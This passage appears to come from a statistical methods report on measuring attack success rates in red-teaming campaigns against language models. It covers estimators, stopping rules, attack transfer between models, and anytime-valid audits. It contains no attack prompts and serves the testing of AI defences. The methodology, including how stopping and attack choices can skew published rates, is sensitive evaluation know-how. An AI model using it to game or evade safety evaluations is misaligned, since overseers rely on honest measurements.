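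Mistakes of this kind could also have ended runs too early. If every flag from the looser check ended its run, 43 runs stopped before an attacker had succeeded, and the number of successes over the full fifteen rounds is between 78 and 121, or 8.3% to 12.8% of runs. The ranges would be 17 to 26 for Opus and 17 to 35 for GPT-5.4, so either model could be the more resistant. If the runs continued after such flags, 78 is the complete count. Survival curves, covered in a later section, can replace such a range with a single estimate, but they assume that the runs cut short would have continued like the others.

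This bracket is far narrower than the one for refinement on Opus 4.8 because it involves at most 43 of 945 runs, compared with about 1,800 of 4,346 searches. Playing those runs to the end would close it, and would take at most 602 more of the 14,175 rounds the plan allows.

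## Estimators for comparing models fairly

Testers can't always continue runs that ended too early, but with a log of every attempt in order, they can often compare models more fairly than by using the published rate. The right calculation depends on what they want to estimate and how they collected the data. In the formulas below, M is the number of objectives, and $X_{it}$ is 1 if attempt t on objective i succeeded and 0 if it failed.

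Several of these estimators are unbiased, meaning only that they are right on average over all the campaigns a plan could produce. In *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, a review of medical trials that change course as results arrive, Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2021) note that unbiased estimators tend to be less precise than biased ones. An average over all trials can also hide large errors in some of them. In one simulation in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022), the true effect was 0.10, but the standard estimate averaged 0.188 in the trials that stopped early. A developer who published only campaigns that ended early could mislead readers in the same way.

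### First attempts only

If every objective gets a first attempt, testers can ignore all the later ones:

$$\hat p_{\text{first}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}X_{i1}$$

First-success stopping can't bias this estimate of the mean single-attempt rate, because the rule affects only later attempts. The estimate requires only a record of which attempt came first and whether it succeeded. For models A and B in the earlier example, the average first-attempt success rates would be 25.5% and 3.0%, with standard errors of 3.6 and 1.7 percentage points. A hundred first attempts per model are therefore enough to compare the two correctly, although the pooled rates gave the wrong result with more than 3,000 attempts.

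The estimate is too noisy for very resistant models. If the mean rate is 0.5%, a campaign with 100 objectives has about a 61% chance of recording no first-attempt success.

An estimate based only on first attempts also misleads when those attempts are unusual, for instance because testers open with their best attack or the attacker needs to learn from refusals. He et al. found that tree search and step-by-step refinement improve gradually with more calls, so their first attempts understate what they can achieve.

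### A fixed number of attempts per objective

Testers who can afford to continue after a success can make the same number of attempts, n, on every objective. If $c_i$ of them succeed on objective i, then for any k up to n,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}@k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-\binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The ratio is the share of all possible sets of k recorded attempts that contain no success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p_i$, a given set contains no success with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so the ratio is an unbiased estimate of that probability. The log only has to record n and $c_i$ for each objective.

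*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which uses this formula for programming problems, warns against the simpler method of substituting the observed rate c/n for p in $1-(1-p)^k$, because it gives results that are too low. For an objective with p = 20%, the true ASR@5 is 67.2%, but the simpler method averages 59.4% when n = 10. The gap shrinks as n grows but doesn't close even when n is more than five times k. Two laboratories using the simpler method with different n would therefore tend to report different rates for the same model.

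The same counts also give an unbiased estimate of the chance that all k attempts succeed, $\binom{c_i}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues traced their near-identical attempts to a fixed attack template used on a model with its randomness switched off. After they switched the randomness on, nearly every response to an objective was distinct. A filter may also return the same refusal every time it blocks an attempt, so identical responses don't always indicate a mistake. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a related error in programming tests, where evaluators count the test cases for one program as if they were separate programs. The equivalent in red teaming would be to count the turns of one conversation as independent attempts.

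If the attacker learns from earlier replies, the order of attempts matters, and testers should count the objectives that broke within the first k attempts. The formula also fails on rows that stopped at their first success. If that success came on attempt N, the formula gives k/N, which for k = 1 is the biased row rate derived earlier.

### Unequal budgets

When testers give up on some objectives earlier than on others, the Kaplan–Meier estimator can still recover ASR@k. Medical researchers use it when some patients leave a study before it ends. Let $n_j$ be the number of objectives that received attempt j, having survived all earlier ones, and let $d_j$ be the number that broke on it. Then

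$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}@k=1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Suppose 10 of 100 objectives break on the first attempt and 9 of the remaining 90 on the second. The testers then drop 41 of the 81 survivors, and 4 of the other 40 break on the third attempt. A tenth of the objectives under attack broke at each step, so the estimated share that survives three attempts is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, and ASR@3 is 27.1%. Dividing the 23 breaks by 100 would give 23%, which counts every dropped objective as surviving the third attempt. Leaving out the dropped objectives would give 23 of 59, or 39%, which discards the two attempts they survived. The missing attempts raise the standard error to about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 if the testers had made all three attempts on every surviving objective.

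For each objective, the log must record the first attempt that succeeded or, if none did, the last attempt before the testers gave up. The method doesn't require attempts on the same objective to be independent, so it works even when an attacker learns from refusals.

Survival analysis requires that the decision to drop an objective be unrelated to how soon the objective would have broken. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) uses survival analysis to predict how many responses it will take for a prompt to produce an unsafe one. Its version of this assumption lets testers set a different budget for each prompt before they start, but not change the budget after seeing the responses. If budgets differ between categories of harm, testers should calculate a separate survival curve for each category and then combine the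 curves.

Suppose the testers dropped the 41 objectives because the model's refusals sounded firm, and none of those objectives would have succeeded on the third attempt. The true ASR@3 is then 23%, and the estimate of 27.1% is too high. If a fully tested second model had an ASR@3 of 25%, the estimate would wrongly rank the first model as more vulnerable. Without an assumption about the dropped objectives, we can conclude from the log only that ASR@3 is between 23% and 64%.

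Kaplan–Meier curves can also correct for false stops. In the earlier example, a judge wrongly flagged 1% of failures as successes, and the success rate after review was 43.5% instead of the true 63.4%. If testers treat each overturned flag as the point where they dropped the objective, the estimate averages 63.4%. This works only if false flags are as common on easy objectives as on hard ones. That condition might not hold for the 43 doubtful runs in Jain and colleagues' experiment, since an attack that triggers a false flag may be close to a real success.

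Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves to compare how many steps agents take before they end a task. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the attack strategies that testers try before the first success and summarizes the results up to a fixed budget. This summary can distinguish models that have the same final ASR but take different numbers of strategies to break.

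### Stopping after several successes

Testers who want a precise rate for each objective can continue until they have r successes, with r set in advance to at least 2. If the last one comes on attempt N, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

This is Haldane's formula from section two. The final attempt is always a success, and the other r − 1 successes are equally likely to be anywhere among the first N − 1 attempts, so the formula gives the probability that the first attempt succeeded, given N. It has the same average as the estimator based on first attempts but much less noise. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) describes it as the unbiased estimator with the lowest variance for this design.

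If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, stopping at the second success takes an average of 40 attempts per objective, compared with 20 when stopping at the first. Over 100 objectives, this gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for the mean single-attempt success rate, compared with 2.2 when using only first attempts. Because each objective's estimate is unbiased, testers can average the estimates even when the objectives differ.

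When p is small, the standard error for one objective is about $p/\sqrt{r-2}$. Six successes give a relative error of 50%, and 27 give 20%, however rare success is. For this reason, *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) discusses the design as a way to estimate rare-event probabilities. At p = 1%, though, 27 successes take 2,700 attempts on average.

Testers need to cap the number of attempts per objective, because they would never stop on one that never breaks. If they reach the cap of K attempts with only s < r successes, they can use s/K as the estimate for that row. The combined rule is still unbiased, by the same argument about the order of successes.

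The log must contain r, the cap and the number of attempts on each objective. The method assumes that p stays constant and that the judge is accurate. If every attempt on an objective fails but the judge wrongly marks 1% of them as successes, it will record six false successes after about 600 attempts, and the estimate will be close to 1%.

### A likelihood for the whole log

The Beta-binomial model behind SABER can combine rows that ended for different reasons. If objective i received $n_i$ attempts and $c_i$ succeeded, testers choose the α and β that maximize

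$$L(\alpha,\beta)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}\frac{B(c_i+\alpha,\;n_i-c_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The mean single-attempt rate is then α/(α + β), and the earlier formulas convert α and β into ASR@k. Feng and colleagues note that the number of attempts can differ between objectives. They also warn that the fitted values describe only one combination of attacker, model, judge and set of objectives.

The formula is the same whether the testers fixed $n_i$ in advance or stopped at the first success. Gandenberger (2017), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, gives the general argument. Let c(…) be the probability that the testers continue after the results in the brackets. For one objective, the probability of observing results $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and then stopping is

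$$c(\varnothing)\,P(x_1\mid p)\;c(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid p)\cdots P(x_N\mid p)\,\bigl[1-c(x_1,\dots,x_N)\bigr]$$

As long as the testers' decisions depend on p only through the recorded results, the factors that describe those decisions don't contain p, so they cancel when an analyst compares one value of p with another. The same is true of rules for choosing the next attack.

Many Bayesians conclude that the stopping rule is irrelevant to inference. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces this principle to the statistician George Barnard in the 1940s. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes Leonard Savage, who at first thought the idea "patently wrong" and later could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it.

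Standard confidence intervals depend on the stopping rule because they account for results that could have occurred but didn't. Suppose 19 attempts at an objective fail and the twentieth succeeds. If the testers had planned 20 attempts, the usual 95% interval for p would run from 0.1% to 24.9%. If they had planned to stop at the first success, it would run from 0.1% to 17.6%. A Bayesian with the same prior (the beliefs about p before testing) would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

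de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, reply that the principle gives much less protection when the prior is only a convenient default. They reran a well-known simulation that sampled until the evidence reached odds of 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25 observations. The odds kept their meaning, but the simulation had drawn its true effects from the same prior that the analysis assumed.

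The stopping rule can affect how much harm a poor prior does, even when the analyst applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose an analyst considers every value of p equally likely, while the true value is 1%. If a campaign stops at its first success, on attempt N, the analyst's posterior mean of p is 2/(N + 2). Over repeated campaigns without a cap on attempts, this averages 6.4%. With 100 attempts fixed in advance, which is also the average length of the stopped campaigns, the posterior mean would average 2.0%.

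How the analyst models differences between objectives matters at least as much. If every objective is assumed to have the same p, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the pooled rate, which is 2.5% for model A in the earlier example. A Beta-binomial fit to the same stopped log would give about 26%, close to the true 25.5%, even though model A's success chances don't follow a Beta distribution. The likelihood argument therefore justifies using stopped rows in a suitable model, but not publishing the pooled rate.

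Gandenberger adds that even a strict Bayesian may have reason to treat campaigns differently based on their stopping rules. If a regulator is known to ignore stopping rules, developers can choose the ones most likely to produce a favourable result. A rule can also be informative, for example if it leads the regulator to suspect an unpublished pilot test.

Like the Kaplan–Meier curve, the Beta-binomial fit can go wrong when testers drop objectives because the refusals sound firm. The testers are then using information about p that isn't in the recorded results, so the decision factors no longer cancel. The fit's forecasts for large k can also be wrong because they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero.

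### Correcting for the choice of attacks

The simplest way to compare models under the same mix of attacks is to fix the number of attempts with each attack family in advance. If an adaptive rule chose the attacks, testers can correct the mix afterwards by weighting. Suppose the target mix gives family a the share $w_a$, and the rule chose the family used on attempt t, $a_t$, with probability $e_t(a_t)$. Over a fixed total of T attempts, the estimate is

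$$\hat R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_{a_t}}{e_t(a_t)}\,X_t$$

where $X_t$ is 1 if attempt t succeeded. Families that the rule chose too often count for less, and neglected ones count for more. Model C in the earlier example yields to one family 2% of the time and to another 20% of the time. If a rule gives the second family 90% of 1,000 attempts, it can expect 180 successes there and 2 with the first family. For an equal mix, each success with the second family counts 0.5/0.9 and each success with the first counts 0.5/0.1. The weighted total is 100 + 10, or 11% of 1,000, which is the correct rate for an equal mix.

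The log must contain the probability of each choice when the rule made it, and every family in the target mix must always have had a nonzero probability. The upper confidence bound rule doesn't meet the second condition, because it always picks the family with the highest total. Weighting can't estimate the success rate of a family that the testers never used, such as the static disguises in Franco's tests of Fable 5.1. Weighting also assumes that each family's success rate stays constant, so it doesn't suit an attacker that is still being trained.

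Weighted estimates are erratic when some attack families have a small probability of being chosen. Suppose an epsilon-greedy rule picks at random from 30 families 30% of the time. Each family other than the current leader then has a 1% chance of being chosen, so testers would have to count each of its successes 100 times to estimate its success rate. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) simulated an experiment with two equally good options, which split the first half of its trials equally and then gave 90% of the rest to whichever option was ahead. Weighting removed the downward bias, but the estimates no longer followed a normal distribution, so ordinary confidence intervals could be wrong.

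Their remedy for a single family a has two parts. It first replaces each weighted result with

$$\hat\Gamma_t=\hat m_t+\frac{\mathbf{1}[a_t=a]}{e_t(a)}\,(X_t-\hat m_t)$$

where $\hat m_t$ is a prediction of the family's success rate from earlier attempts. Only the error of the prediction now gets the large weight. It then averages these values, giving less influence to attempts made when the family's probability was small. This introduces a slight bias but produces reliable confidence intervals in large samples. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026), published in October, extends this approach to rules that adapt to each case and let some probabilities shrink towards zero.

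### Searching first and measuring afterwards

Testers can avoid these corrections by separating the search from the measurement. They search freely for the best attack on each model, freeze it, and then make a fixed number of new attempts with it on objectives not used in the search. The search can stop at any point without biasing the final rate, because the rate excludes its results.

The estimate describes an attacker with that search method and budget. A single search can be lucky or unlucky, though, as the spread between Tava's three training runs showed. Testers should therefore repeat the search R times and average the fresh success rates:

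$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar X_r$$

Here $\bar X_r$ is the success rate on fresh attempts of the attack found by search $r$. Testers must log search attempts separately from fresh ones and record the budget of each search. The method fails if testers look at the fresh results and then improve the attack, because those results are then part of the search.

When the final rate is estimated only from fresh attempts, the search attempts don't contribute to it. Nie and colleagues compared similar methods in simulations with 8 to 40 total draws. When an epsilon-greedy rule chose the options, inverse-probability weighting had 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of the plain average. Holding out half of the data increased the error by only 23% to 35%. A likelihood that conditioned on the rule's choices reduced the error by 6% to 48%, but this method requires exact knowledge of the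 rule and some added randomness in its decisions. For most red teams, fresh attempts are probably the better choice because they don't require recorded probabilities or a model of the search.

### What to hold equal between models

Running the same list of attacks on every model takes little effort and is easy to repeat, and later differences in the testers' skill can't affect the result. But the list may favour models that contributed fewer of its attacks. Suppose two models are equally resistant, and each attack works 60% of the time on the model where testers found it and 30% of the time on any other. If 80% of the list comes from the first model and the rest from the second, attacks will succeed 54% of the time on the first and 36% on the second. On a third, equally resistant model that contributed no attacks, they would succeed only 30% of the time, so it would look the safest.

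Taking equal numbers of attacks from each model would remove the bias in this example, but real attacks don't transfer equally well in both directions. In the prompt-injection competition studied by Dziemian and colleagues, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that attackers also hijacked other models on an average of 82.5% of the tasks where they had hijacked GPT-5, compared with 39.1% of those where they had hijacked DeepSeek-R1. A list of attacks developed on a weak model can therefore make strong models look safer than they are. It is better to take the attacks from models outside the comparison, or at least to publish results by source model.

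Old attack lists can also greatly understate how often a new attack would succeed. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed the attacks from a competition, unchanged, on models released later. They succeeded 22% of the time against GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, compared with at most 0.2% for the attacks in existing agent benchmarks. CAISI found a similar gap when it used tailored attacks.

Testers can instead allow the same number of calls to each model and let the attacks differ. He et al. give three reasons for this choice: every attack that lacks access to a model's internals has to call the model, providers restrict access through rate limits and account bans, and anyone can count the calls. This limit's weakness is that an attack can make fewer calls to the target by doing more preparation.

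A limit on money or computation better represents an attacker constrained mainly by those resources. But outsiders usually can't measure the computation used by a commercial model, and prices change. If one model costs five times as much per call as another, the same budget buys a fifth as many attempts on it. The higher price does hinder an attacker, but it doesn't mean the model's defences are stronger.

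Spending equal effort on tailoring attacks to each model comes closest to reproducing the threat from a determined attacker. But effort is hard to measure, because an expert may achieve more in an hour than a novice does in a week. Testers also learn from the first model they attack and may do better on the second. Using separate teams or randomizing the order of models would reduce this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the model under test, from transfer attacks, developed on another model. Testing one model with direct attacks and the other with transfer attacks would compare two different quantities.

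To rank models, the best default is probably to run the same automated search on each one with the same number of target calls, then measure with fresh attempts. A shared list of attacks from models outside the comparison is a useful second test because it shows whether the ranking depends on the search. Neither test is informative if the attacks succeed on nearly everything. Kaur calculates that if an attack would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 85% of the time, five failures are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of an attack with rates of 90% and 10%.

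### Uncertainty by objective

Using the same objectives on both models makes the comparison more precise, because some objectives are hard on every model. Let $D_i$ be the difference between the two models' results on objective i, and $\bar D$ its average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the paired standard error, which comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024):

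$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(D_i-\bar D)^2}$$

Suppose testers break 40 of 100 objectives on one model and 30 of the same 100 on another. If they treat the two results as independent, the gap of 10 percentage points has a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be luck. But if 28 objectives broke on both models, 12 only on the first and 2 only on the second, the paired standard error is 3.6 points, so the gap is 2.8 times its standard error.

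Repeated attempts on one objective are related too. Ten attempts on each of model A's 100 objectives would give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points if testers treated all 1,000 attempts as independent. NIST's statistical guidance distinguishes between estimating performance on those same 100 objectives and on the wider universe of similar objectives. The correct standard error is 1.1 points for the first and 2.7 points for the second. The second is larger because another sample might contain more of the easy objectives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

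When there is no simple formula for a statistic's uncertainty, testers can estimate it with a bootstrap, which resamples the data. They draw M objectives at random with replacement, keep every attempt on each one for both models, and recalculate the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of related results in this way. If several objectives are rewordings of one request, testers should resample them together. If they ran more than one search, they should also resample whole searches.

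An alternative is a statistical model that estimates each objective's difficulty and separates the sources of variation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full version of NIST's guidance, recommends this approach for benchmarks. Neither method corrects for a biased judge or for testers dropping objectives because they looked hard.

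### The minimum record

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define the ASR ambiguously and omit its calculation from the accompanying code. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. In early 2026, NIST invited comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That draft covers automated benchmarks, but adaptive campaigns need a fuller record.

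At a minimum, a campaign should publish one record per attempt. Each record should include the model version and settings, an identifier for the objective, the attempt's place in the order, the attack family, and the model on which testers developed the attack. If a rule chose the attack at random, the record should also include the probability of that choice. It should show the judge's first verdict, any later correction, and whether the model refused, answered harmlessly, returned nothing, or never received the request because a filter blocked it. It should also include any calls to helper models.

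For each objective, the testers should state the planned cap and why they stopped: a success, the cap, a technical fault or a decision to give up. For the whole campaign, they should publish the stopping and allocation rules, the date they fixed them, the results of any pilot test and the judge's error rates on each model. None of this requires them to release a harmful request, a working attack or a dangerous answer, because identifiers and verdicts are enough for every calculation in this table:

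| Question | Design | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a single attempt succeed? | One first attempt on every objective from the same attack mix; any stopping rule afterwards | Average of first attempts |
| How many objectives break within k independent tries? | The same n attempts on every objective, with n at least k and no early stopping | $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, averaged over objectives |
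| How many break within k tries when budgets differ? | First-success stopping, with budgets that don't depend on the responses | Kaplan–Meier curve |
| How easily does each objective break? | Attempts until r successes (at least 2) or a cap | (r − 1)/(N − 1), or s/K at the cap |
| How do success chances vary between objectives? | Many objectives, with decisions based only on recorded results | Beta-binomial likelihood |
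| How often does a stated mix of attacks succeed? | A fixed mix, or random choices with logged, nonzero probabilities | Plain average for a fixed mix; inverse-probability weighting otherwise |
| How well would an attacker with a given search budget do? | Several searches per model with equal target calls, then new attempts on new objectives | Average success rate on the new attempts |

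## Tests that stay valid when a campaign can stop at any time

The standard errors in the previous section assume that testers didn't stop because a comparison looked convincing. In practice, testers may watch the gap between two models' refusal rates and stop once it is statistically significant. This raises the false alarm rate well above the nominal 5%, but some tests keep their error rate however often testers check the results.

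### Checking after every batch

By the usual convention, a difference is significant if luck alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. That 5% applies to a single check. If a red team attacks two equally resistant models in batches and tests the difference after each batch, every check gives luck another chance. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how quickly these chances add up. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for equally spaced checks, and the stricter threshold that would keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%:

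| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm with a 5% threshold | Threshold needed at each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not given |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given |

With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain eventually. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 100 checks with no true effect and found a false-alarm rate of 37.6%, in line with Pocock's figure. Waiting for a large sample does not fully solve the problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a study of online experiments, simulated some users who stopped only if a sample-size calculation also suggested they had enough data. Their false-alarm rate was still more than double the nominal rate after 10,000 observations.

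Pocock applied the stricter threshold to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth analysis, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good, was about 4%. This would have been significant in a single planned test, but with five checks the threshold was 1.58%.

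Such corrections were rare at the time. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had examined interim results, and of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. According to Gluud and Thorlund's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (2025), the corrections became routine only after American and European regulators endorsed them in 1998.

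A red team could use the same thresholds, but it would have to decide the number of checks in advance, which is difficult in an open-ended search. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that the results alone may not reveal repeated checking, so readers need to know how the testers collected the data.

### A bet against the developer's claim

Abraham Wald published a different solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test, which factories used for quality control during the Second World War. It compares two hypotheses about a rate. After each observation, it multiplies a running product by the probability of that observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Testing stops when the product is large or small enough. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical trials rarely adopted the test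 because it can go on for a very long time when the true rate lies between the two hypothesized rates.

Suppose a developer claims that every attempt on its model has at most a 5% chance of success, while the testers suspect a chance of about 15%. A success is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%, so each success multiplies the evidence against the claim by 3. Each failure multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. The evidence starts at 1, and the testers reject the claim if it reaches 20. After three successes in 10 attempts, and after four in 14, it stands at

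$$3^3\times 0.895^7\approx 12\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3^4\times 0.895^{10}\approx 27$$

The testers can therefore reject the claim after the fourth success but not after the third. With an ordinary test, they could have rejected it after two successes in seven attempts (p = 4.4%). But that check alone would have a false-alarm chance close to the 5% limit, and checking again after later attempts would push the total chance above it.

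The calculation is equivalent to a series of bets. A tester starts with one dollar and always stakes 10.5% of the current total on the next attempt succeeding, at odds of 19 to 1, which are fair for an event with a 5% chance. A success then triples the total and a failure leaves 89.5% of it. If the attempt's true chance is p, the average multiplier is

$$3p+0.895\,(1-p)\approx 1+2.1\,(p-0.05)$$

If the developer's claim is true, this is never above 1, so no strategy can make money on average. Suppose the tester stops on reaching 20 dollars, and let c be the chance of ever doing so. The average final total is at least 20c, but it can't exceed the starting dollar, so c is at most 1/20. This result, called Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole campaign, even if the tester checks after every attempt.

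Statisticians call such a total an e-process. It can't be negative, and if the claim under test is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the testers stop.

### Why adaptive attacks do no harm

The argument requires only that each attempt have at most a 5% chance of success, given everything that happened before it. The attempts need not be independent or equally likely to succeed. Under the developer's claim, the 5% limit holds whichever attack the testers choose next, so they can switch to an attack family that has been working, stop an objective at its first success, or let the attacker learn from refusals. They can also change the size of their bets, as long as they set each bet before seeing the result.

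They can't leave failures out of the log, though, or reset the evidence to 1 after an unpromising stretch. Ten fresh starts could raise the false-alarm rate to 40%.

The judge's mistakes also affect the test, because it counts recorded successes. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success and the judge also counts 2% of failures as successes, the recorded rate is 6.9%. In an unlimited campaign, the chance of a false rejection would be around 20% instead of at most 5%. Testers who know the judge's error rate can avoid this by testing the recorded successes against 6.9%.

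The test needs many more attempts when the true success rate is low. If every attempt has a 30% chance of success, the evidence reaches 20 after about 14 attempts on average. At 15% it takes about 50, and at 10% about 350. A fixed plan that makes 40 attempts and rejects the claim if at least five succeed has a 4.8% false-alarm rate and a 74% chance of detecting a true rate of 15%. The sequential test needs slightly more attempts on average at 15%, but it will eventually detect that rate and can finish much sooner against a weaker model.

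*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general rule that the logarithm of the evidence grows in proportion to the number of observations, at a rate set by how far apart the two hypotheses are. A badly chosen alternative can prevent this growth. With the bets above, the logarithm falls on average if the true rate is below 9.2%. At a true rate of 8%, the test would miss the violation more than half the time, no matter how long the campaign ran.

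### What a rejection establishes

Rejecting the claim is evidence that at least one attempt had more than a 5% chance of success, but it doesn't estimate the average rate. Suppose 99 of 100 objectives are unbreakable and one breaks half the time, so the mean single-attempt rate is 0.5%. Testers who started with the weak objective would need about seven attempts to reject the claim. If they first made 20 failed attempts on other objectives, the evidence would fall to 0.11, and they would then need about 12 attempts on the weak one.

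The test also doesn't rank models. If testers reject the claim for one model after 14 attempts but can't reject it for another after 60, the claim may still be false for the second model. The testers may have been luckier or chosen better attacks on the first.

### A paired test for two models

To compare models A and B, testers can send the same attack to both and ignore the cases where both break or neither does. If only A breaks, they multiply the evidence that A is weaker by 1.5. If only B breaks, they multiply it by 0.5. When the chances of success are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the average multiplier is

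$$1+\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}$$

This is at most 1 if A is no easier to break than B, even if the two models tend to break on the same attacks. In the earlier example with 100 shared objectives, 12 broke only on the first model and 2 only on the second. The evidence that the first is weaker is $1.5^{12}\times 0.5^2\approx 32$, which is above the rejection threshold of 20. But testers who would have reported a difference in either direction should require 40, because they are running two tests.

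If the testers choose the attacks adaptively, a rejection shows only that A is weaker against at least one of the attacks they used. Model C from the earlier example is weaker than model D against one attack family and stronger against the other. A long enough campaign could show both that C is weaker than D and that D is weaker than C, because each result is true for one family. To rank the models, testers should draw every objective and attack at random from the same stated mix. The test then compares the models' average rates under that mix, and the testers can still stop at any time.

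Testing models on a fixed list differs from drawing items at random, because one model may do better on the items that come first. Simulations in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a test designed for randomly drawn items could produce a false winner on a fixed benchmark. This happened when the models had opposite strengths on different items but nearly equal averages, or when turns of the same conversation were related.

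Their own method updates the evidence only after a complete run of the benchmark. Within each run, it groups related items into blocks and bets on each block in proportion to its share of the benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, it ranked 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models after two complete runs. By comparison, 9 of 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking over 20 runs, always because of three closely matched models. A red team with a shared list of attacks could use the same design, but the result would apply only to that list.

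### An audit that can end in two ways

The tests described so far can reject a claim of safety but can't support one. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) pair two hypotheses so that an audit can end with evidence for or against a claim. Their method concerns accuracy rather than attacks. It looks for a failure mode, which they define as a sufficiently common kind of input on which the model's average score falls below a threshold.

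The audit tests two null hypotheses. The first, about the model, is that no failure mode exists. The second, about the auditor, is that within a set budget of m observations, the auditor will have found a failure mode and will keep testing inputs from failing groups. Rejecting the first means the model has failed the audit, and rejecting the second means it has passed. The audit runs an e-process for each hypothesis and stops when either reaches 20. The hypotheses can't both be true, so running two tests doesn't raise the 5% limit on false conclusions.

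Zhou and colleagues prove that a model can't meaningfully pass before the budget is used up. Until then, an auditor who is about to find a failure can have the same record as one who never will, so any test that often passed models early would also pass many that were about to fail.

Even after m observations, a pass is evidence only about that auditor's search. It supports the claim that the model has no failure mode only if the auditor's choices would eventually settle on failing groups whenever a failure mode exists. With such an auditor, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows. But this holds only in the limit, and a red team with a finite budget can't verify that it has searched long enough.

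In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a model's accuracy on 448 graduate-level science questions, varying its weakness in chemistry and using a threshold of 85%. An adaptive auditor, which predicted where the model would fail and tested those questions, detected the weakness much more often than auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance. The fixed-plan auditors often passed the defective models. These passes were formally correct because the auditors had not found the failure mode, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence of safety.

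The abstract mentions conclusions after as few as 20 observations. The science experiment reached a conclusion after 15 to 25, but its auditor already knew where the weakness was. A team that has to search will usually need more. The adaptive auditors also took longer to pass a model that had no weakness.

Searching weakens the test partly because early failed bets shrink the evidence before the auditor finds anything, as in the example with 20 failures. The most powerful version of the test therefore divides its initial stake among many possible starting points, so some of the stake is still unbet when the auditor begins to succeed. It also estimates the failure rate from earlier observations instead of fixing it in advance.

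In the second experiment, the system extracted 28 categories of social information from 81 clinical notes. Its overall agreement with human annotators was 88%, but it fell below the 83% threshold in 11 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the same version of the test again did best.

Applying this to red teaming would require a way to measure how common a kind of attack is. The experiments counted only failure modes that covered at least 5% of inputs, whereas a working attack may be a tiny fraction of what users normally send. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when an auditor generates its own test cases, because the conclusions then apply to the generated mix, which may differ from real use.

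### How much a clean result shows

A campaign with no successes can also be treated as a bet, this time against the hypothesis that every attempt has at least a 5% chance of success. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 1/0.95, and any success reduces it to zero. The evidence reaches 20 after 59 failures in a row.

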